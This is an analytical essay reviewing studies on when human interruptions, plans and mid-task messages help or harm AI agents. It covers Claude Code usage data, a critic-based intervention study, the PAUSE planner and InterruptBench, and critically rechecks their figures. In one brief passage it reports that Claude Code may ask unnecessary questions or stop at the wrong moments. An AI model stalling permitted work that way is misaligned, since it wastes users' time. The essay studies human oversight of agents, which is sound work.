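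Another problem with counting interruptions per turn is that users who give the agent more to do in each turn have more time to find a reason to interrupt it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that prompts from people it rated as experts at their task each led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users also have longer turns, their interruptions per minute may not have risen.

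The rate may also miss some corrections. A message typed without pressing Esc doesn't end the turn, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether it counts as an interruption.

### Why people stop the agent and why it stops itself

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons.

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
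| To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
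| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The published reasons cover only 68% of the interruptions. The largest group, at 32%, combines adding missing context, which may help a run that was going well, with correcting a mistake. If that share is the same for experienced users, they stopped the agent for one of these two reasons in about 3% of turns.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of when it is uncertain, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

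These figures probably no longer describe how Claude Code behaves. In recent versions, terminal sessions start in auto mode, which leaves most approvals to the classifier and encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. New users today will therefore see fewer approval requests than new users in the study did, and probably fewer questions.

### What happened after a correction

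Anthropic studied its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give agents more freedom. It is also the only company with this much data about Claude Code. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the underlying sessions to check Claude's classifications. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by a vendor's research group called Jellyfish Research, begins to study the subject from outside Anthropic by combining Claude Code activity records with productivity measures from GitHub. To isolate the effect of an interruption, it would also need similar runs in which nobody interrupted.

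The closest evidence on outcomes in Anthropic's February study comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is only a correlation. The product improved over the same months, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so interventions could have fallen even if each one was useful. The two figures may also describe different sessions, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

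It is also unclear what counted as an intervention. If users interrupt 9% of turns, a session with 3.3 interruptions would last about 37 turns, but a typical session in the later report had about four turns. Either Anthropic's staff have much longer sessions than other users, or the count of interventions includes other things, such as ordinary follow-up messages.

The later report, from June 2026, covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It looks at sessions that hit trouble, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or the user expressing frustration. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if Claude judged that it succeeded and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 4% of their troubled sessions, and experts in 15%. With partial successes included, the figures were 60% for novices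 and about 80% for everyone from intermediate to expert. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%.

Anthropic suggests that expertise is valuable partly because it helps users steer the agent in the right direction. The comparison accounts for the type and value of the task. If anything, it may understate experts' advantage, because their troubled sessions seemed to involve harder problems.

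But Claude rated each person's expertise from the same session, partly by whether the person tended to correct the agent or the other way around. Spotting a mistake and explaining it well would make someone look more expert, so some of the link between expertise and success could come from how Anthropic measured expertise.

These recovery rates also don't measure how often corrections work, because a session counts as recovered even if the agent hits a failed test and fixes the problem without help. The report also treats a user's objection as a sign of failure, so correcting the agent can itself put a session in the troubled group. Outside researchers have some material for studying corrections in SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions from which Anthropic took some of its examples.

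### Longer runs and the chance of noticing

The average turn in the June report produced about 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, so most people can't be reading everything as it appears. The average turn had around ten actions, but about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 per turn.

Suppose a mistake can happen at any moment, and that a correction works only if it comes within *w* minutes. If a person looks at the log every *g* minutes, the chance that they look in time is

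$$P(\text{look in time}) = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{g}\right)$$

If there are three minutes to correct a mistake, someone who checks every minute will always look in time. Someone who checks every ten minutes has a 30% chance of looking in time, and someone who returns only at the end of a 45-minute run has about a 7% chance. These are upper limits on the chance of noticing the mistake, since a person can look at the log and miss it. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, so a person who waits for a turn of that length to finish will still look in time.

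Longer runs therefore make it less likely that someone will notice a problem in time, unless they keep checking or something alerts them. Claude Code writes a one-line recap for people who have been away, but only at least three minutes after a turn has finished.

People also seem to be less involved in complex work. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

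Missing a mistake during the run often wastes time without doing lasting harm. Only 0.8% of the actions in the same data appeared irreversible. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test it before releasing it. But the library page has no test to catch a chart showing loans instead of visits, so somebody has to notice the mistake before the agent sends the email.

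## When stopping an agent helps and when it harms

Anthropic's counts don't show how often an interruption saved a run that would have failed, or how often it ruined one that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without interruptions and worked out when interruptions save more runs than they ruin.

### The break-even failure rate

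Suppose an agent working alone fails a share *p* of its tasks. Interrupting it rescues a share *r* of those failures, the recovery rate, and spoils a share *d* of the successes, the disruption rate. Out of all tasks, the interruptions rescue *pr* and spoil (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Interrupting helps when this is positive, which means *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, or

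$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. An agent that fails less often than this does better if left alone.

Vasudev and colleagues tried this in a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household robotics. The agent failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued 12% of its failures and spoiled 56% of its successes, so the break-even failure rate is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. Since 89% is higher, interrupting should help. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points.

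The published rates fit 150 runs, with the agent trying each task three times:

| | Succeeded with interruptions | Failed with interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed alone (134) | 16 | 118 |
| Succeeded alone (16) | 7 | 9 |

In the pilot, interruptions rescued 16 runs and spoiled 9, even though the disruption rate (*d*) was 4.7 times the recovery rate (*r*), because there were far more failures to rescue than successes to spoil. Vasudev and colleagues confuse the counts with the rates when they write that *d*/*r* was below 1 wherever interrupting helped. In the pilot, only the ratio of the counts, 9 to 16, was below 1. The same confusion leads them to recommend against interrupting when *d*/*r* is above 1, which would have ruled out the pilot they present as a success.

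A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate. The disruption rate comes from 16 successful runs, so its 95% interval is about 33% to 77%, and the difference between 16 rescues and nine losses could easily be due to chance. In the full experiment on 202 tasks, the same agent failed 94% of the time. At that failure rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points using the pilot's rates. The actual gain was positive but smaller, between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

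### A program that predicts failure

In these experiments, a program decided when to interrupt the agent. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, which they call a critic, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually failed. The critic then estimated the chance of failure at each new step. When the estimate passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure, ending "Please reconsider your approach." The agent had 15 actions per task, and the critic could interrupt up to three times.

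The researchers ran both methods with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence, making four variants. They tested three agent models on ALFWorld, 30 GAIA questions and 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. The changes below are in percentage points, calculated from the published success rates.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
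| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
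| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The largest gain, 2.8 points, is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. The losses with MiniMax are far too large to be due to chance.

Many of those losses came from agents that never answered. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In one example, a Qwen agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted, so it searched the web instead. The critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without giving its original answer.

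The "paradox" of the title is that an accurate critic did so much harm. In tests on held-out runs, the critic rated a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. But it seems to have been much worse at telling them apart in use. In one pass through HotPotQA with Qwen, it interrupted at least three times in 78 of the 100 tasks. The agent alone had failed only 42 of the 100, so it could complete at least 36 of the interrupted tasks on its own. Interrupting at random moments at the same rate gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic. The title's conclusion would be more convincing if the critic had stayed accurate while interrupting.

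That pass had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, which lowered the success rate from 58% to 54%. These counts are more trustworthy than the totals in the paper's appendix, which lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax. Those totals would nearly cancel out, so they can't produce a loss of 25 points or more, and they don't match the ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery that Vasudev and colleagues give for MiniMax.

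### What a perfect critic could gain

Vasudev and colleagues also estimate the largest gain a perfect critic could achieve by interrupting only runs that would otherwise fail. They report this gain as 3–8 points in one place, 4–8 in another and 1–3 in the conclusion. The best figure to use is the 4.0 to 7.7 points in their HotPotQA table, because the table includes the success rates used in the calculation.

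The ceiling is low because undoing a step or adding a vague warning rarely rescues a failing run. The paper instead attributes it to the disruption caused by correcting an agent midway, but a perfect critic never interrupts a successful run, so *d* is zero and the ceiling is just *pr*, the failure rate times the recovery rate. Qwen failed 43% of the questions, so its ceiling of 7.7 points implies a recovery rate of 18%. The same calculation gives 11% for MiniMax. A correction that rescued more failing runs would raise the ceiling.

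They suggest instead running the agent twice and keeping the better result. They report a maximum gain of 11–17 percentage points in their text but 6.7–11.0 in their table. This approach would raise Qwen from 57% to 68%, but a person or program would have to recognise the better result every time.

Two separate runs can differ by chance, which inflates both the recovery rate *r* and the disruption rate *d*. If the better of two runs succeeds 68% of the time, as estimated above, about 11 tasks in 100 must go from failure to success when the agent simply tries again. That is more than the seven recoveries in the pass with Qwen.

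*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a more careful comparison, which continues a run from the same agent state with and without a "refresh", in which the software queries the agent's environment again. Repeating this at different times shows when a refresh rescues a run and when it harms one. The gain reached 9.33 points when the agent was working from a severely outdated observation, though the new observation wasn't the only source of the benefit. An agent still following the old version of a plan file is in a similar situation.

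### Why people might do better

The warnings indicated that something might be wrong, but not what. A person who has checked the library spreadsheets can tell the agent that the visits are in the column headed "gate". Vasudev and colleagues also tried longer warnings, written by the agent's own model. These raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it reached without warnings, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. But the agent's own model had no new information, and their published template only gives a probability of failure and asks for a different approach.

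The harm also came at a point when people rarely interrupt. In every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues examined, the agent alone would have completed the task in its first step or two, so a person would hardly have had time to pause it. The researchers recommend not interrupting during the first two steps, but this may not suit harder tasks. On ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded 8.6% of the time with warnings throughout the run, but 5.8% when the critic could interrupt only late, the same as with no warnings.

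People also choose which runs to interrupt. The *p* in the formula then has to be the failure rate among the interrupted runs, not the agent's overall failure rate. If a person interrupts a share *q* of all runs, the change in the overall success rate is

$$\Delta = q\,\bigl[p_I\,r_I - (1-p_I)\,d_I\bigr]$$

where the subscript *I* means that each rate applies to the interrupted runs.

Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a correction rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of successful ones. Interrupting then raises the success rate only if more than 25% of the interrupted runs would otherwise have failed. Interrupting every run would lower the success rate by 2 points. But if the person interrupts only one run in ten, and three quarters of those were going to fail, the success rate rises by 2 points, even though the person misses most of the failing runs.

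People had less reason to be selective in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, where editing fixed 12% of runs with the faulty currency plan and ruined at least 14% of the runs that would have succeeded with the good alarm plan. At these rates, editing breaks even only when at least 54% of runs would otherwise fail. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different tasks, but it suggests that people shouldn't routinely edit plans that usually work.

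No one has published the failure rate among runs that people choose to interrupt. Anthropic's users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten, which suggests that people are selective but doesn't show how often they are right to interrupt.

### Errors that agents repair themselves

Even when a person correctly spots an error, the agent may be about to fix it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents working on websites and in desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 (52%) without help. Agents repaired 55% of the errors in tasks on a simulated desktop (659 of 1,202) and 33% in a separate set of web tasks (66 of 201).

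In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and returned to the airline's website three steps after that. Most repairs were quicker, with a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, although the slowest took 78.

An interruption is therefore more likely to be necessary if the person waits briefly first. Of 100 errors on the desktop tasks, the agent never repairs about 45 and repairs the other 55, at least half of them within two steps. After two steps, at most 73 errors remain unrepaired, so the share that the agent will never repair rises from 45% to at least 62%. Waiting is a bad idea if the next step is an email to twelve branch managers. Waiting also helps less with mistakes like the library agent's, which give the agent no sign that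 anything is wrong.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, but 18.0% when they repaired only some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Part of this gap may be due to task difficulty, since errors in easier tasks are probably also easier to repair. Even so, a person who corrects one mistake should check for others.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, a program that predicts, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will repair it. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, and combines patterns learned from earlier errors with a language model's judgement. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 73–74% for the three agent models tested. The best competing method for each model scored 62–73%.

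Claude 3.7 Sonnet never repaired 44% of its errors in the test. Among the errors that ReCoF flagged, about 70% went unrepaired, but ReCoF missed a quarter of all unrepaired errors. That is a useful improvement in selectivity, but someone must first detect that an error has occurred before ReCoF can be used. Duan and colleagues didn't carry out any interventions, so we don't know whether acting on the predictions would help agents complete more tasks.

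### A plan before the first edit

Another approach is to pause every run at the same stage, whether or not anything looks wrong. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pauses a coding agent when it first tries to edit the project's source code. In 500 recorded runs, this came a median of 60% of the way through, after the agent had read files, reproduced the bug and run tests.

Their software blocks the edit and sends the task and the log so far to a second language model, the Planner. The Planner can't run commands or open files. It writes one plan that identifies the likely cause of the bug, the code to change and the repair. The software adds this plan to the agent's context as a message from the user, and the agent continues from where it was.

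The agent ran on Qwen3-coder, a fairly small model, and the Planner on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Patel and colleagues tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and on a second set of 300 in nine other languages. A repair counted as successful if it passed hidden tests. With the agent software SWE-agent, the success rate rose from 50.2% to 65.0% on the Python set and from 28.3% to 43.0% on the second set. On the Python set, it also rose by 6.0 percentage points with Pi and 16.8 with OpenHands, two other agent programs.

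For OpenHands, the plan rescued 106 of the 273 tasks the agent had failed alone and lost 22 of the 227 it had solved, a recovery rate of 39% and a disruption rate of 10%. These rates give a break-even failure rate of 20%, well below the agent's actual 55%. In the ALFWorld pilot, the break-even rate was 82%.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether the plan's content mattered. They took 223 failed runs, restored each to the point of the agent's last recorded reasoning before its first edit, and let the agent continue with different messages.

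| Message added | Failures rescued |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9 (4.0%) |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 (5.8%) |
| A plan from the agent's own model | 12 (5.4%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 (9.9%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) |

Asking the agent to reconsider, which is much like the warnings Vasudev and colleagues used, hardly helped. Giving it a good plan rescued six times as many runs. This is strong evidence that the agent can use a correction mid-task if the correction contains what it was missing.

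Bad plans made some successful runs fail. Of 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 26 failed when resumed with a plan from a weaker Planner, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, compared with ten when resumed with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol and ten when resumed with no plan. Restarting from a saved state therefore causes some failures by itself, which researchers would wrongly attribute to the plan if they omitted the no-plan comparison.

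GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the fixes in its training data, since the bug reports and their fixes are public. Even if it hadn't, it is a much stronger model than the agent and may have worked out most of the repair in the plan, leaving the agent only to write the code. A person who doesn't know the solution would probably write a less useful plan.

The exact timing of the pause mattered less than the content of the correction. Patel and colleagues compared four pause positions on 161 of the failed runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing a new plan at each. Pausing at their usual position rescued 35% of the runs, pausing after 20% of the agent's actions rescued 27%, and pausing immediately before the edit and pausing after 90% of the actions each rescued 31%. None of the other positions differed significantly from the usual one. A late correction can therefore still work, at least in software, where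 the agent can change the code again.

Resuming a paused run wasn't clearly better at rescuing failures than starting over. Fresh runs given the same plans from the start rescued 81 of the 223 failures, compared with 79 for the resumed runs. Across the full Python set, the agent used 33% fewer tokens when resumed. Once someone has found the right correction, the main reason to resume is to save time and money, unless the run has done work that would be hard to repeat.

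Patel and colleagues also compared their single pause with two methods that monitor the agent. LivePlan requests advice when simple rules detect signs of trouble, such as repeated actions. Its success rate on the Python set was 61.8%, compared with 65.0% for the single pause. The SICA overseer reviews the run periodically and reached 67.6%, but its reviews cost about $232 in total, compared with $26 for the single pause. Neither difference in success rate was statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that one pause is more effective than rule-based monitoring. There is much clearer evidence that it costs less than periodic review.

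If the agent paused at a fixed point, a person wouldn't have to notice a problem before stopping it. In the library case, a good point would be just before the agent merges the spreadsheets, when the column it will use is already in the plan. The person would still have to check that the column is the right one.

### Weighing a question against the user's patience

SteER, the research system from *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, pauses only when it estimates that asking the user is worth the interruption. Suppose someone asks it about the competition facing a new yoga studio. SteER proposes several directions for research, such as prices or locations, and either pursues them all or asks the user which to keep. It asks if the expected gain is greater than the cost, which it calculates as

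$$C = C_0\left(1 + \frac{n}{T}\right)$$

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the base cost of a pause, *n* is the number of earlier pauses within the same main direction, and *T* is the number the user is willing to tolerate there. In the main experiment *C*<sub>0</sub> was 0.7 and the total tolerance was three pauses. With three main directions, *T* is 1 for each, so the first question in a direction costs 0.7 and the second costs 1.4.

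To estimate the gain, SteER predicts which directions the user would drop, adds up the work that dropping them would save, and subtracts the value the report would lose. A direction's value depends on how well it fits the user's interests and how much new material it covers.

The formula therefore doesn't count the benefit of a factual correction like the one in the Freon-12 case. The system's designers suggest adding factors such as factuality, but they haven't tested this.

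SteER's cost is the user's patience, which the recovery and disruption formula leaves out. Both belong in the decision. If an interruption costs the person *c* in time and effort, and a successful task is worth *V*, interrupting is worthwhile when

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d > \frac{c}{V}$$

The left-hand side was 0.168 for the coding agent in OpenHands. If a person could write equally good plans, reviewing every run would be worthwhile as long as each review cost less than about a sixth of the value of a working repair.

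The researchers tested SteER on 200 questions, with a language model playing the user. Another model scored how well each report covered the points that mattered to that user. SteER scored 85.7 out of 100, while the best competing system scored 79.5. With a base cost of 0.4 or more, SteER asked fewer than three questions per report on average. A language model left to decide when to pause asked far more often.

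The simulated user had the list of points on which the report would be scored and chose directions to match them. It never got tired or gave a bad answer, so more questions could hardly hurt. Scores generally fell as the pauses became less frequent. The researchers acknowledge that real users may be less consistent. The human readers in their study were 12 graduate students who saw only the finished reports and never answered SteER's questions, so the study couldn't measure how much the interruptions would have bothered them.

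## InterruptBench and corrections sent as messages

The simplest way to correct a working agent is to send it a message, without editing any plan or file. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents adapt to such messages. Each message arrives partway through a run, and a program checks whether the agent completed the task.

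### Three kinds of message

InterruptBench uses the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which run on working copies of five websites: a shop, a shop's management system, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways, so that the first request is flawed and a later message corrects it. In an invented example, the user wants to know how many orders a shop cancelled in March 2023.

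- Addition: the user asks how many orders the shop cancelled, then adds that they only want those from March 2023.
- Revision: the user asks about May 2023, then says they meant March.
- Retraction: the user asks about cancelled orders over $100 in March 2023, then says to drop the $100 minimum.

All three versions end with the same question, so the original answer still applies.

The agent first works through the faulty request to the end. The software then replays the first 60% of that run, inserts the message and lets the agent carry on, without resetting the website. The original run, without the message, serves as the comparison. Both runs begin with the same actions, so they can differ only after the message.

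Most of these tasks are fairly short, although the paper's title describes them as "long-horizon". Opus averaged 11 actions on the incomplete requests, so the message typically arrived after about seven.

### Results for six models

The table shows the success rate without the message, then with it, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
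| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

(The captions of two appendix tables swap the labels for rescued and lost tasks. Read literally, they would have the revision messages ruining 86 of Opus's tasks, which contradicts the paper's own success curves.)

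When agents completed a task after an added requirement, they usually did so within ten actions. Opus completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. Sonnet completed 40% and 44%, and Haiku 33% and 38%. If an agent on a similar task is still working ten actions after a correction, it's worth checking whether it understood the correction.

Without the message, runs on the wrong request almost never succeeded, because the agent was answering a different question. Runs with an unnecessary condition succeeded much more often. Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without a message, even though Zou and colleagues had checked by hand that every message was necessary. Opus may have ignored the extra condition in some of these tasks, and in others the condition may not have affected the answer. For example, if every order cancelled in March was over $100, dropping a $100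 minimum would change nothing.

### The recovery rate and the missing comparison

Sorting Opus's tasks by the outcome of both runs gives the recovery and disruption rates.

| Outcome for Opus | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded only with the message | 70 | 86 | 41 |
| Succeeded only without it | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Succeeded either way | 21 | 3 | 44 |
| Failed either way | 73 | 75 | 74 |

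For tasks with added requirements, 143 runs failed without the message, and 70 of those tasks succeeded with it, a recovery rate of 49%. Of the 22 that succeeded without the message, one failed with it, a disruption rate of 5%. The net gain was 69 tasks, or 42 percentage points.

This is a far better result than the critic's warnings achieved in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, but comparing it with the run without the message makes the message look more effective than it is. That run never received the missing requirement and was still marked against the full task. An agent that doesn't know the user wants only March can succeed only by luck, so the 42 points mostly reflect the value of knowing what the user wants.

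Measuring the effect of learning the requirement this late would take a third run, in which the agent has the full request from the start. Zou and colleagues don't include one. If Opus completed 75% of the tasks in that run, the delay would have lowered its completion rate by 20 points, whereas a result of 55% would mean the delay had no effect on the rate.

Opus failed 73 to 75 tasks whichever kind of message it received, and the totals for the other models are similarly steady. Many of these may be tasks that the model can't do even with a perfect request. If so, the agents were following the corrections fairly well and failing for other reasons. But the published totals don't show whether the same tasks failed each time.

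Opus's low disruption rate isn't typical. Across all six models, messages that added requirements spoiled 20 of 105 successful runs and retractions spoiled 45 of 203, about a fifth in each case. Chance probably accounts for some of these failures.

These losses occurred even though every message was true and relevant. The benchmark therefore can't test how agents handle mistaken corrections, and an agent that obeyed every message without question would have an advantage on it. Real corrections are less reliable; in *Plan-Then-Execute*, for example, people made the good alarm plan worse.

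The software also chooses when to interrupt and supplies the right correction, so the benchmark tests only the last two of the five conditions: whether the agent takes up the correction and whether it then finishes the task. The combined chance of meeting those two was 64% using the invented figures in the first section, while the recovery rates in InterruptBench were 49% for additions and 53% for revisions.

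Correcting the agent's own mistake could be even harder. In InterruptBench, the user made the mistake, and the agent only has to accept that the user now wants something else. The library agent would have to give up a conclusion it had reached itself and already used to build a table. InterruptBench also sends the correction as a message, which the agent is bound to see, while SWE-Touch tests edits to shared files, which the agent might not notice.

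### An update that never reached the page

One published case comes closer to an agent's own mistake. The user asked how walking to Carnegie Mellon University compares with driving, and the agent entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point. After the agent pressed "Go", the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland.

In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message, but the "From" field and the route still had the old starting point, and its final comparison used the times for that old route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field, recalculated the routes and reported the difference.

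The library agent could fail in the same way if it accepted the correction but kept its old table. A reply that acknowledges the correction is therefore weak evidence that the agent has applied it. The person should check that whatever the agent produced from the old information has changed.

Zou and colleagues also argue that successful agents reuse their earlier work instead of starting again, but their action counts don't support this well. For retractions, they report that Opus took an average of 12.1 actions with the message and 20.2 without it. Sixty per cent of 20.2 is about 12, so if 12.1 covered the whole run, there would be no actions left after the message. The 12.1 seems to count only the actions after the message, so the interrupted runs would have taken about 24 actions in total.

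For additions, Opus took 10.1 actions with the message and 11.1 without it. If these counts work the same way, the agent had already done more than half of a run and still needed only about one action fewer than in a complete run on the simpler request. Someone with a short task like these would usually lose little by starting over with the full request.

### Several messages, early and late

Zou and colleagues also tested requests with several kinds of fault. A request might leave out one detail, get another wrong and include an unnecessary condition, and a separate message would correct each fault. The table shows success rates after different numbers of messages.

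| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Each message supplies information that the agent needs, so a rise in success with each one is expected and doesn't show that agents benefit from frequent interruption. Zou and colleagues suggest that the third message to DeepSeek interfered with the earlier ones, but its success rate fell only from 21.2% to 20.6%, a difference of one task.

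Comparing the last column with the earlier results for one added requirement is more informative, because by the end of both experiments the agent has been told everything. Opus succeeded in 55% of tasks after one addition and 42% after three mixed messages. DeepSeek fell from 30% to 21% and Mistral from 22% to 14%, while Haiku stayed at about 38%. The comparison is rough because the requests differed, but it suggests that several corrections are harder for some models to incorporate than one.

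The evidence on timing is weaker. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through the original run, and in 57% when it came at 80%. Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%, and DeepSeek's from 30% to 24%. The paper concludes that large models can repair a run late, while smaller ones get stuck in their earlier assumptions. Sonnet doesn't fit that pattern, and part of the table appears to be a copying error. Haiku's results at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, and Mistral's at 80% are identical to Qwen's. Without those rows, the data are too limited to support a rule about model size.

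Updates can also arrive while a model is still reasoning about a single problem. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested this on mathematics and programming in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), and performance dropped by up to 60% when the update came late. One failure they describe is "self-doubt", in which the model does worse while trying to incorporate the new information.

### Newer models and the full request

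No InterruptBench scores for newer models seem to have appeared, but three other benchmarks from 2026 include the comparison it lacks. In their main tests, new messages arrive between the agent's turns rather than during its work, so they are closer to follow-up requests than to interruptions.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned ordinary tasks into conversations of up to seven turns. The user reveals details gradually, revises some of them and switches between related tasks. The last turn completes the original request. On 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 86% when given the full request and 84% through the conversation. GPT 5.5 went from 86% to 80%, a difference of three bugs, and Kimi K2.6 from 86% to 72%. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, largely because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn. The drop in mathematics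 is harder to attribute to chance or a tool-call limit. GPT 5.5 answered 99% of simple word problems correctly when given the full problem at once and 80.5% after the conversation.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with almost the same title as the InterruptBench paper, found much larger losses. It tested eight models on 125 tasks, given either as a single request or through a conversation in which the user repeatedly replaced earlier values and withdrew earlier conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks on 59% of the single requests, 34% of the easiest conversations and 18% of the hardest. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 61%, 38% and 22%. The hardest conversations averaged 37 turns in an earlier trial, so they are a stress test, much more demanding than one correction from an attentive user.

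Their control experiment shows that the length of the conversation was only a small part of the problem. When the first turn contained the full request and later turns contained only confirmations, the average score was 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single request. When the request changed during conversations of the same length, the average was 0.47. In another test, the researchers gave the model an exact statement of the final request but left the old conversation in its context. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below 0.78. Restating the whole request after several corrections therefore helps, and starting a new run with it may help more.

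Spreading out the requirements had the opposite effect in FeatureLoop, a set of 61 programming tasks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in Claude Code. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when given all the requirements upfront, 51.6% when given them in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. For GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, the figures were 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%.

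I suspect the difference is mainly because FeatureLoop's later requests build on the earlier ones and never cancel them, so nothing in the agent's context becomes false. Each stage also gives the agent another full turn to work on a smaller part of the problem.

FeatureLoop's failure reports are closer than InterruptBench's messages to correcting an agent's own mistakes, because they identify which stated requirement its program doesn't meet. Even so, only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two attempts, and a fifth of the successful repairs left another requirement unmet. The reports describe a symptom and leave the agent to find the cause, whereas the plans that fixed 35% of failures in the PAUSE experiments also described the repair.

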